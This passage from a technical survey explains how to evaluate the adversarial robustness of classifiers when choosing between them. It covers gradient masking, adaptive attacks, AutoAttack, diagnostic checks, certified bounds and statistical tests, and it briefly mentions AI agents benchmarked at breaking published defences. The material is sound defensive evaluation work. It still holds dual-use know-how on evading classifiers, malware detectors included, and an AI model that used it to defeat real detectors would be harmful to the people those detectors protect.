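The networks' advantage came at least partly from the shape of their output. Their score is $g=1/(1+e^{-h})$, where $h$ is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so its gradient is

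$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}=g(1-g)\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor $g(1-g)$ is 0.25 on the decision boundary but only about 0.0001 for a file that scores 0.9999. The attack stops when a step barely changes the score, so it stopped after a few steps for most malicious files. Stopping this early is only weak evidence that no evading file existed.

Biggio and colleagues then added the density term, which pulls the search towards known legitimate files even where the score is flat and gives it no direction. The attack succeeded much more often against the networks, whether the attacker had full or limited knowledge. It also did better against an RBF SVM with $\gamma=1$. It did worse against the linear SVM, as it had with handwritten digits.

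Neither version of the attack tested all the candidates fairly, so a designer should run both and keep the stronger result for each file. Lowering $h$ instead of $g$ also improves the attack. The two always rise and fall together, so the same files evade, but the factor $g(1-g)$ disappears from the gradient. The hidden units have similar factors, so this removes only part of the flatness.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

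Deep learning researchers later made the same mistake on a larger scale. They call its cause gradient masking, a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist.

Gradient masking can arise without any change to the model's decisions. If a network's raw score for the correct class is 2 higher than for the only other class, the usual training loss has a gradient of size $1/(1+e^2)\approx0.12$ with respect to that lead. Multiplying all the raw scores by 100 changes neither the labels nor which inputs are vulnerable, but it raises the lead to 200 and shrinks the gradient to about $10^{-87}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. FGSM and PGD then no longer move the input, and the network appears perfectly robust.

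Defensive distillation, an early defence that trained a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had much the same effect. *Auto-ART* reports that Carlini and Wagner defeated it with a better-designed optimisation attack.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a single conference. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a near-synonym for masking, and broke under attacks tailored to each. Attacks designed for the particular classifier under test are called adaptive attacks.

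Attacks adapted to a particular defense are often simple. A classifier that rounds every pixel to one of eight levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. An attacker who knows this can leave out the rounding when computing the gradient and put it back when checking the result. If the classifier adds random noise to its inputs, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

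Tramèr and colleagues did the same to thirteen more defences in 2020, although the designers of those defences had already attempted adaptive attacks. *TriShieldRAG* draws the lesson that the simulated attacker must know how the defence works and be free to change strategy in response. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

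### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill, and two teams may attack the same model with very different success. Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to give everyone the same minimum standard. It has no settings for the evaluator to get wrong, and it combines four attacks:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD with an automatic step size, applied to the usual training loss.
- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a ratio of differences between class scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so it defeats the masking in the example above.
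- **FAB** looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack, released in 2020, combines four attacks, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein used it to re-evaluate more than 50 defended models and, according to *Auto-ART*, found lower robust accuracy than first reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard also from 2020, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

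Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, show why this matters for model selection. They used the adversarial training method TRADES on CIFAR-100. These two runs had identical settings and differed only in the random seed:

| Accuracy | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| Ten-step PGD | 24.41% | 28.72% |
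| APGD-CE | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack, all four attacks | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable run is more accurate than the other run on clean data and under PGD, so a designer who looked only at those two measures would choose it. But under AutoAttack it is only about half as accurate as the other run. Most of the difference comes from Square Attack, which lowers accuracy more than any of the gradient attacks even though it uses less information about the model.

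The risk depends on the hyperparameters. Li and colleagues trained ten networks with each combination of settings and called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, they counted:

| Weight on the robust part of the loss | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
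| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With a weight of 3 and a batch size of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 also reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to none, but with a weight of 1 all ten were still unstable. A tuning loop that scored these settings with ten-step PGD would compare reliable scores for some of them with inflated scores for others.

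Li and colleagues trace the problem to the attack that TRADES uses in training. The attack alters an image to change the network's output, and training then reduces the difference between the outputs on the altered and clean images. This can make the network robust, but it can also make the network's gradients useless to the attack. In some epochs, the unstable network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. This is a warning sign in any adversarial training run, because it means the attack isn't working. Some runs recovered by themselves later in training.

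### Standard and automated testing in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. It is a good minimum, but several recent results show that it can miss a lot.

A simulated attack can be too weak because it has the wrong goal. Some defences add dummy classes to the network, then convert dummy labels back to the real classes. AutoAttack tries to make any other class score higher than the correct one, and a dummy class is the easiest to raise. It therefore reports success and stops, even though the defended system still gives the right answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that this leads to severe overestimates of robustness. To fool such a system, an attack has to push the input away from both the correct class and its dummy.

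Diffusion purification is a randomised defence that uses an image-generating model to clean each input before classifying it. According to *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests of it used incorrect gradients and too few random samples. With both corrected, the defence's robustness collapsed, even in versions that took a majority vote over several runs. Repeated attempts help an attacker more than they would against an ordinary classifier, because each run draws new randomness. An image that the system labels correctly in 90% of runs has only about a 0.5% chance of being labelled correctly every time in 50 submissions.

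AutoAttack can also be too weak against ordinary networks. *Auto-ART* cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models by handling cases in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient. Scionis and colleagues tested an ImageNet model that had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 3, but 15.5% under their largest ensemble. An error of nearly 5 points could reverse many published comparisons. Scionis and colleagues point out that AutoAttack doesn't show the evaluator how far its result is from the worst case.

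Papers that propose unusual defences now sometimes include an adaptive attack on them. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a classifier that compares each image with reference points that depend partly on the classifier's own provisional labels. A tiny change to the image can flip a provisional label and move the reference points abruptly, so Wang warns that ordinary gradient attacks would overstate the classifier's robustness. The proposed test combines AutoAttack with attacks on several surrogates, including the network without the new component. This is much better than running AutoAttack alone, though an outsider has more reason than the inventor to keep looking for a weakness.

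AI agents may soon provide many more outside attackers to test defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al.) gives an agent a defence's paper and code, and the agent must produce images that defeat the defence. Checking the answer only requires running the classifier on the images. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The 51 were difficult to find because the vast majority of the 211 shortlisted defences still did not run after a few hours of work.

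In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences from course exercises but only 37% of the published ones. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on published defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises, 75% and 79%, but 13% and 30% of the published defences. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and agents have become much more capable since, so 37% is best read as a minimum for current agents. A designer can add an agent to the collection of attacks used to test a classifier. If the agent succeeds, the defence is broken, but if it fails, the classifier's score is still only an upper bound on its robustness.

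### Diagnostic checks

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists too few steps, a bad step size and the wrong loss among the common reasons for overestimating a defence. Most such faults leave traces that a designer can look for:

| Check | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Attack an undefended model | Accuracy stays high | A bug or bad settings in the attack |
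| Raise the budget until the attacker can change anything | Some inputs still survive | The search is failing |
| Use many more steps | Accuracy keeps falling | The attack had stopped too early |
| Compare one large step with many small ones | The single step does better | The gradient misleads the attack after it leaves the starting point |
| Restart from random points, or change the loss | Many new successes | The search gets stuck |
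| Try random changes of the same size | They fool the model where the attack could not | The gradient is useless |
| Run transfer and query attacks | They beat the full-knowledge attack | Gradient masking |
| Repeat the test on a randomised classifier | Results differ between runs | Too few samples of the randomness |

The check with an unlimited budget should account for any other limits in the threat model. An attacker who can change every pixel of an image can replace it with a picture of something else, so accuracy should drop to zero. But if the attacker can only add keywords to a PDF file, some malware may remain detectable however many they add.

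The designer should increase the number of attack steps until the classifier's accuracy stops falling. When *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the number from 10 to 500, two earlier training methods, MART and UIAT, lost accuracy sharply. The paper's own method stayed more accurate than both throughout. Once accuracy levels off, adding steps no longer strengthens this attack, but a different attack might still lower accuracy further.

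*Fluently Lying* (2026) describes transfer attacks outperforming full-knowledge ones as the primary sign of obfuscated gradients. It found the opposite in an object detector, where transfer attacks had almost no effect, and took this as evidence against obfuscated gradients. A failed transfer attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it may also fail when the surrogate is a poor match for the target model. The paper adds other evidence, including attacks that grew stronger with more steps, and leaves testing with the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

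Agreement between different kinds of attack is hard to use as evidence that a defence is robust. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that gradient attacks succeeded 31.2% to 37.2% of the time and gradient-free attacks 18.7% to 31.5%, and concludes that the robustness is genuine. But the defence reduces the precision of its inputs, which can both flatten the gradient and hide small changes from a query attack, so both kinds of attack could fail for the same technical reason. An attack that takes the reduced precision into account is more informative. The paper did try adaptive attacks, which had moderate success.

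Some checks inspect the attack itself instead of its success rate. The First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC), which Li and colleagues used to diagnose TRADES, estimates how much the attacker could still gain. Let $x^k$ be the altered input after $k$ steps and $v$ the gradient of the loss there. Under an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{FOSC}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle x+\delta-x^k,\,v\rangle=\varepsilon\|v\|_1-\langle x^k-x,\,v\rangle.$$

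With a budget of 1, a gradient of $(3,-1)$ and an attack that has changed two features by $(1,\,0.5)$, FOSC is $4-2.5=1.5$. The attack has moved the second feature the wrong way, and changing it by $-1$ instead would raise the loss by about 1.5. A high value therefore means that the attack hasn't converged. In the unstable runs, FOSC jumped while accuracy under PGD hardly changed, so it revealed a problem that wasn't visible in the accuracy curve. Li and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC passes a threshold.

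However, FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so an attack that never moved looks as if it had converged perfectly. FOSC is suited to the jagged loss of an unstable TRADES run, but it would not have detected the problem with the scaled-up network above. A designer should therefore also record how many inputs have a gradient at or near zero.

*Auto-ART* uses FOSC in an automatic screen that runs before any compute-intensive attack. It reports that 92% of the configurations the screen flagged did have masking. For model selection, the share of masked models that the screen misses would matter more, because those are the models that score best in comparisons.

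Extra attacks can only lower a model's score, as with the nested ensembles, so the designer can concentrate on the current leader instead of testing every candidate equally. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that a stronger attack lowers B's score from 65% to 35%. A now leads, and the designer runs the stronger attack on it too, which lowers its score from 48% to 46%. The designer can stop there, because more attacks can't raise B's score.

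### Choosing by certified lower bounds

The alternative is to choose classifiers by a lower bound on robust accuracy. For each test input, a verifier tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the classifier's decision. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. True robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

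TreeCert, the tool for decision trees described earlier, provides such a lower bound. Calzavara and colleagues describe the attacker by rules with costs, which suits data such as loan applications better than a distance does. In their example, lowering the first feature by up to 1 costs 5, raising the second by up to 1 costs 4, and the attacker has a budget of 10. Starting from $(6,8)$, the attacker can lower the first feature to 4 or raise the second to 10, but not both, because that would cost 18.

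A cruder analysis that tracks features separately would include the point $(4,10)$ and might report an attack that nobody could carry out. TreeCert counts how often the attacker uses each rule, which helps to exclude such combinations. Checking every possibility is impractical for larger problems, because an attacker who can flip 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion choices for each input. Calzavara and colleagues explain how to extend the method to forests but leave the implementation to later work.

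For large neural networks, exact verification usually takes too long. Randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* credits to Cohen and colleagues, avoids analysing the network's internals. It classifies many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most common label. If that label wins at least a share $p>\tfrac12$ of all possible noisy copies, no change with an L2 length below

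$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A vote share of 90% with $\sigma=0.5$ gives a radius of 0.64.

The noise level $\sigma$ is a hyperparameter, and it has to match the attack budget. The formula gives the vote share that each noise level needs:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
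| 0.25 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.997% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 69.1% | 84.1% |

More noise lowers the vote share needed, but it also makes images harder to recognise, so the actual vote share falls and clean accuracy usually suffers. The best noise level $\sigma$ tends to rise with the budget. The designer should therefore try several values and compare certified accuracy on validation data at the budget in the threat model. Networks classify noisy images more accurately when trained on equally noisy ones, so each value of $\sigma$ normally needs its own training run.

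The number of noisy copies also limits the certified radius. The method can only estimate the vote share from these copies, so it uses a lower confidence bound. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only 99.3%, which caps the radius at about $2.46\sigma$. With 100,000 copies the cap rises to about $3.81\sigma$, still too low for the top right entry in the table, which needs $4\sigma$. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the underlying network on its own, and the smoothed classifier has to process many copies of every input in use.

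Certified accuracy can also mislead a designer. A low value may mean that the model is weak or that the proof method is too conservative for it, so choosing the highest value favours models that are easy to certify. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound, so it is unfair to compare one model's certified accuracy with another's accuracy under AutoAttack. Verifiers can also have bugs. *Auto-ART* reports that SoundnessBench, a test suite by He and colleagues, exposed bugs in three established neural network verifiers. Attacking the certified inputs is a useful precaution, because a single success within the certified budget means that the proof or the code is wrong.

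Using both bounds for every candidate shows what the designer really knows. Suppose that three models have these results on 1,000 test inputs:

| Candidate | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| C | 38% | 52% |
| D | 44% | 49% |
| E | 30% | 43% |

The designer can rule out E because its upper bound is below D's lower bound. Either C or D could be better, since C has the higher accuracy under attack and D has the higher certified accuracy. If the designer has to choose now, D is the safer option because it can be at most 8 points worse than C, whereas C can be up to 11 points worse than D.

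With more time, the designer can work on the 140 inputs for which C has neither a proof nor a successful attack. If a stronger attack succeeds on more than 80 of them, C's upper bound drops below 44% and D is the more robust model. If a better verifier certifies more than 110, C's lower bound rises above 49% and C is the more robust model. If neither happens, similar work on D's 50 unresolved inputs may still separate the two. If that fails too, the designer has to decide on other grounds, such as clean accuracy.

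## Sample size, random seeds and repeated selection

Even with a strong attack, an evaluation measures robust accuracy on a limited number of inputs. Suppose candidate C labels 52% of 1,000 attacked inputs correctly and candidate D labels 49%, as in the certification example. Another 1,000 inputs would give a different gap, which might favour D.

### Standard errors and paired tests

If a classifier's true robust accuracy under an attack is $p$ and the designer draws $n$ inputs independently, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

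$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a classifier's true accuracy is 50%, an estimate from 1,000 inputs has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so about 95% of samples give a figure within 3.1 points of the true one. The standard error is 5 points with 100 inputs and 0.5 points with 10,000.

If C and D had faced separate samples, the standard error of the gap between them would be 2.2 points, and a gap of 3 could easily be luck. Testing both on the same inputs gives a sharper comparison, because inputs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. Let $b$ be the number that only C gets right and $c$ the number that only D gets right. Then

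$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If $b=60$ and $c=30$, the gap is still 3 points but its standard error is 0.9 points. McNemar's test gives the probability that 90 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 30, which is about 0.2%. If the two models disagreed on 300 inputs instead, split 165 to 135, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the evidence for C would be weak.

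Robust models tend to fail on the same inputs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) compared how 16 successfully trained networks handled the same 500 inputs under AutoAttack. Agreement between networks averaged 0.82, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation. Agreement was only 0.39 for a network whose training had collapsed, so pairing results by input would help less there.

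To run a paired test, the designer has to save the result for every input, not just the percentages. The formulas also assume independent inputs. If a malware test set contains 50 variants of one program, they may all evade detection or all be caught, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formulas give.

### Training runs and attack restarts

A paired test compares two trained models. To compare two settings, the designer also needs to know how much the result varies when a model is retrained with the same setting but another random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data.

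Changing only the random seed can change certified accuracy greatly. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while certified accuracy, measured on 100 inputs, had a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals.

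However, the figure of 28.9 comes from the steepest part of the curve. Mean certified accuracy fell from 81.6% to 22.3% as the budget rose from 0.006 to 0.008, so a tiny shift in one network's curve moves its score by tens of points. Unlike many networks that researchers certify, these also had no robust training. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) found much less variation in smoothed classifiers. Over five runs on handwritten digits, the average certified radius was between 0.9 and 1.8, with a standard deviation of at most 0.007. An average over all radii is less sensitive to a steep drop than accuracy at one budget.

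Le and Cao also split the 100 inputs in half to check whether the seeds that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation between the two halves was at least 96.6% for digits but as low as 31.1% for photographs of frost on Mars. They consider picking the best seed unsound. It seems defensible if the designer will use the selected model itself and checks it on new inputs, but the result then doesn't describe the setting that produced the model.

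With $m$ training runs whose scores have standard deviation $s$, the uncertainty about a setting is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{m}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For three runs, $s=2$ points and 1,000 inputs at 50%, the standard error is 2.0 points. Using 10,000 inputs lowers it to 1.3, but adding inputs without more runs cannot bring it below 1.2. The designer also has to estimate $s$ from the same few runs. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) allows for this with 95% $t$-intervals over three or four training seeds. Such an interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean with three seeds, and 0.7 with ten.

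Attack results can also vary with the random seed. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) repeated an attack with three seeds on eleven image classifiers. The standard deviation in accuracy was at most 1.2 points for any one classifier and 0.3 points for the average of all eleven.

Restarting an attack from more random points can only lower a candidate's score, so every candidate should get the same number of restarts. How much restarts matter depends on the attack. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) searched for the smallest successful change. Using one attack setting instead of eight reduced performance by 4%, and also cutting the repetitions from five to one brought the reduction to between 15% and 19%. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that restarts made only a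 marginal difference to robust accuracy under PGD.

### The best of many looks better than it is

Suppose that a designer tries 100 settings, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and measures each with an independent error. The highest of 100 normally distributed errors is on average 2.5 standard errors above zero. On 1,000 inputs, the winner therefore appears to have about 54%. The table shows the expected overestimate in percentage points:

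| Settings tried | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

When all settings are evaluated on the same validation inputs, the errors in their scores are rarely independent. An unusually easy sample raises every score, so it doesn't affect which setting scores highest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the overestimate from choosing the best of 100 settings on 1,000 inputs falls from 4.0 points to 1.8. Random variation in training increases the overestimate if each setting is trained only once.

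Every saved epoch is also a candidate for selection. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the epoch selected using validation data and the epoch that performed best on test data, using clean inputs only. No selection criterion had the smallest gap in every case, and the ranking of the criteria changed when they were also used to decide when to stop training.

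The final test in the tuning loop uses fresh inputs and an attack not used for tuning, which removes the overestimate that comes from the validation inputs. Retraining the winning setting with new seeds shows whether its score came from a lucky run. If the designer then compares ten finalists on the test set and keeps the best, the winner's test score is also too high, by about 1.5 standard errors when the errors are independent.

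Reporting every candidate tried, including the failures, lets readers judge how much of the best candidate's lead could be luck. A 3-point lead is much stronger evidence of a real difference after trying two candidates than after trying 200.

### Unequal tuning and the graph benchmark

If one algorithm is tuned over 100 trials and another is run only with its published settings, testing both on fresh data removes the part of the first one's score that came from luck in picking the best trial, but not the advantage of its better tuning.

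Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, measured how much tuning matters for graph neural networks. These networks classify items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations, from the features of each item and its neighbours. The attacker adds or removes links. The benchmark tests seven attacks, including a simple one that uses no model at all, with both evasion and poisoning, on six datasets. For most of them the procedure is:

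1. Split the items at random five times, with 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.
2. For each split, tune every target and every surrogate by the same procedure, choosing the settings with the best clean validation performance.
3. Train each chosen target three times.
4. Attack 50 test items that the target classifies correctly: ten with the most links, ten with the fewest, ten with the largest margin, ten with the smallest margin and ten at random.

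The experiments took 453,461 training runs, 78% of them for tuning. Tuning changed attack success rates by −16.4 to +19.1 points relative to the same tests with fixed settings, with a mean absolute change of 5.2 points. Tuned targets were generally easier to attack on two of the citation datasets, but sometimes harder on a third. Because the effect varies in size and direction, a designer can't correct for an untuned rival with a fixed adjustment.

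The rankings also changed. After tuning, the simple attack's success rate on GIN and GraphSAGE networks fell by 9.2 points on average, and its average rank among the seven attacks worsened by 2.7 places. The choice of items had an even larger effect. Earlier studies had often left out items with many links, which are hard to attack, and including them lowered attack success by 9.8 points on average.

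The benchmark tuned the defences by the same procedure but with different numbers of trials. One defence had 4,374 combinations of settings to choose from and another had 6. The tuning also used clean data, so the benchmark doesn't show which settings resist attack best. Some of the rankings rest on small differences. Against one common network on the Cora citation data, with one link changed, the best evasion attack succeeded 32.1% of the time and the next best 29.6%. Their standard deviations over the 15 runs were 3.5 and 5.2 points, so the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points if the runs are independent. Ngo and colleagues say they do not intend to rank attacks, which seems wise when the gaps are this small.

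### The "evaluation worst case"

Even when every candidate gets the same tuning, the attack may search harder on some than on others. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) addresses this for vision models by searching computer-generated scenes. A program turns 13 to 69 numbers, which control properties such as lighting, shape and pose, into an image and its correct answer. The models estimate surface angles, pick out chairs or locate human joints, and the attacker looks for the scene that produces the largest error.

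They compared five training methods with five seeds each, giving 25 models per task. Six search algorithms each got a million queries against every model. They then tested each model on the worst scenes found for all the others. If $S_j$ is the set of worst scenes found for model $j$ and $\ell_i(u)$ is model $i$'s error on scene $u$, the evaluation worst case of model $i$ is

$$\widehat W_i=\max_j\;\max_{u\in S_j}\;\ell_i(u).$$

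The cross-model tests mattered most for the proposed method, Simple-PAT, which trains on difficult scenes found during training. On the harder chair task, Simple-PAT's average worst error was 0.55 when each model was searched separately and 0.87 when scenes from other models were added. Its advantage over the best rival fell from a factor of 3.2 to 2.6. The separate searches missed far more in an early version of the simpler chair task, where colours jumped unpredictably whenever other settings changed. There, they found an error of 1.13, compared with 3.11 when scenes from other models were added.

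The same check works for evasion and needs little compute. The designer tests every candidate on the altered inputs that fooled the others, at the same budget. One drawback is that adding a new candidate can lower the scores of the existing ones, because they are then also tested on the inputs that fooled it.

Nugent and Deng compared training methods with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the ranks of the seeds' scores. With five seeds per method, the smallest possible two-sided $p$-value is 0.0079, which occurs when every seed of one method beats every seed of the other. With three seeds per method, the smallest is 0.1, so the result cannot be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

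Five seeds were too few for the surface-angle task. Simple-PAT's average worst error was 27 degrees, compared with 37 to 51 for the other methods, but one seed's error reached 44 degrees and three of the four comparisons were not significant. In a simulation, the test detected a true ratio of 1.5 only 33% of the time with five seeds, compared with 84% with fifteen. In a repeat of the experiment with fifteen seeds, all four comparisons had $p$-values of 0.002 or less, although two seeds still had errors above 40 degrees.

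These results support the claim that Simple-PAT usually has a lower worst error under this search, but they don't establish its true worst error. Nugent and Deng prove that, under mild assumptions, the search would eventually find the true maximum, but also that a large jump can come after any number of queries. Over the last quarter of the search, the ratio between Simple-PAT and its best rival changed by less than 1% on every task. This is reassuring, but the ratio would also barely change if the search were stuck.

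### Shortcuts that can reverse a choice

Testing on fewer inputs adds random error, which the designer can calculate. If two models disagree on a share $q$ of inputs, a gap of $d$ reaches two standard errors at about

$$n=\frac{4q}{d^2}$$

inputs. With disagreement on 10% of inputs, a 2-point gap takes 1,000 inputs and a 1-point gap takes 4,000.

Wang tested on 5,000 ImageNet images, five per class, to save computation, and reported gains of 1.5 to 2.7 points for four existing models. If the old and new classifiers disagreed on 10% of images, detecting a 1.5-point gain would take about 1,800 images, so 5,000 would be more than enough. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting the smallest gain on CIFAR-100, 0.4 points, would take 25,000 images, but that dataset has only 10,000 test images.

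Running fewer attack steps or fewer attacks is riskier than testing on fewer inputs, because it can inflate one candidate's score more than another's. If this produces the wrong ranking, testing on more inputs would only make the designer more confident in it. In two comparisons in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), robustness improved under a simpler attack but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

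A short attack also needs a suitable step size. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested ten-step PGD on cybersecurity classifiers and found that the conventional step size, 0.01, gave the weakest attack of the five step sizes tried. The paper attributes this to clipping at small budgets, but another possible cause is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, even if the budget is 0.3.

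Some shortcuts save compute with little or no loss. Once an input has evaded a classifier at a fixed budget, the remaining attacks on it are unnecessary. PGD with a fixed step size can also start to cycle, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* found that stopping at that point saved a lot of compute, with similar or better attack results. For healthy networks, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* found that 20-step PGD with five restarts ranked inputs by difficulty in almost the same order as AutoAttack (agreement of 0.984). This PGD attack is therefore a reasonable first screen, except for models with gradient masking.

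The simpler chair task shows what omitting attacks can do. CVaR is a rival method that trains only on the hardest 5% of each random batch. These are the average worst errors that different searches found, before the cross-model tests:

| Search | CVaR | Simple-PAT |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.023 | 0.383 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.43 | 0.62 |
| TuRBO, which models the error to choose its next queries | 3.42 | 1.71 |
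| All six searches | 3.62 | 1.77 |

Random sampling alone would favour CVaR, which is the wrong choice under the full search. For quick evaluations, Nugent and Deng recommend three of the six searches. These three gave the same significance results as all six on every task and came within 5% of the full result for 87 of the 100 models. But they leave out TuRBO, so they miss Simple-PAT's largest failures on this task.

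Before dropping an attack, the designer can run it on a few hundred random inputs for every candidate and count the inputs where it succeeds and the other attacks fail. If there are none in 200 inputs, the attack could still lower the candidate's score by up to about 1.5 points, at 95% confidence. The designer can ignore a drop that small when the leading candidate is 5 points ahead, but not when it is only 1 point ahead.

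## What choosing by the worst case leaves out

A designer who picks the candidate with the highest accuracy under the strongest simulated attack treats every input as if an attacker had sent it. Critics object to this and several other assumptions behind the worst-case rule, but most of their objections have a reasonable reply.

### Attacks may be rare

Suppose an ordinary classifier has 95% accuracy on clean inputs and 5% under attack, and a hardened one has 86% and 55%. The worst-case rule picks the hardened classifier by 50 points. If attackers manipulate a share $p$ of inputs, the expected accuracies in percent are

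$$95(1-p)+5p\qquad\text{and}\qquad 86(1-p)+55p.$$

The two classifiers are equally accurate overall when the share of inputs that attackers manipulate is $p=9/(9+50)$, or about 15%. In general, this break-even share is the clean accuracy lost by hardening divided by the sum of that loss and the robust accuracy gained. If attackers manipulate only 1% of inputs, the ordinary classifier is right 94.1% of the time and the hardened one 85.7%.

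*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a real comparison of this kind between an undefended network and two hardened ones. The network hardened by adversarial logit pairing was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The network hardened by adversarial training was never the best choice, although it was more robust than the undefended network and more accurate on clean images than the logit-pairing network.

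The break-even share is only as reliable as the robust accuracy used to calculate it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) lists adversarial logit pairing among the defences that later work broke with a simple change to the attack, so its break-even share of 7.1% was probably too low. In the first example, if a better attack cut the hardened classifier's robust accuracy from 55% to 30%, the break-even share would rise from 15% to 26%.

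Errors also differ in cost. If an error on a manipulated input costs $k$ times as much as any other error, the break-even share becomes $9/(9+50k)$:

| Relative cost of an error under attack, $k$ | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.18% |

Spam filters belong near the top of the table because blocking an important email does more harm than delivering an advertisement. A company that could lose its whole network to one malicious file belongs near the bottom, and the rarity of attacks is a weak reason for it not to harden its classifier.

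The stronger reply is that the attack rate can change quickly. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes how spammers design message templates to score low on current filters, then send them to networks of hijacked computers that turn them into individual emails. One template that works can therefore become a large share of all mail. If the share of manipulated inputs jumped from 1% to 30%, the ordinary classifier's accuracy would fall from 94% to 68%, and the hardened one's from 86% to 77%.

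*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) models a game in which the choice of classifier affects the attack rate, because attackers compare the cost of an attempt with its expected gain. In the example, attacks succeed 95% of the time against the ordinary classifier and 45% of the time against the hardened one. If an attempt costs between 45% and 95% of what a success is worth, attacking is worthwhile only against the ordinary classifier. Attacks then become more common while the designer uses the ordinary classifier and less common after a switch to the hardened one, which gives the designer a reason to switch back. If the hardened classifier costs nothing extra to run, the game is in equilibrium when attackers manipulate 15% of inputs, which is the break-even share. Few attacks on a hardened classifier therefore don't show that it was unnecessary, since it may be deterring them.

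### Real attackers may do something else

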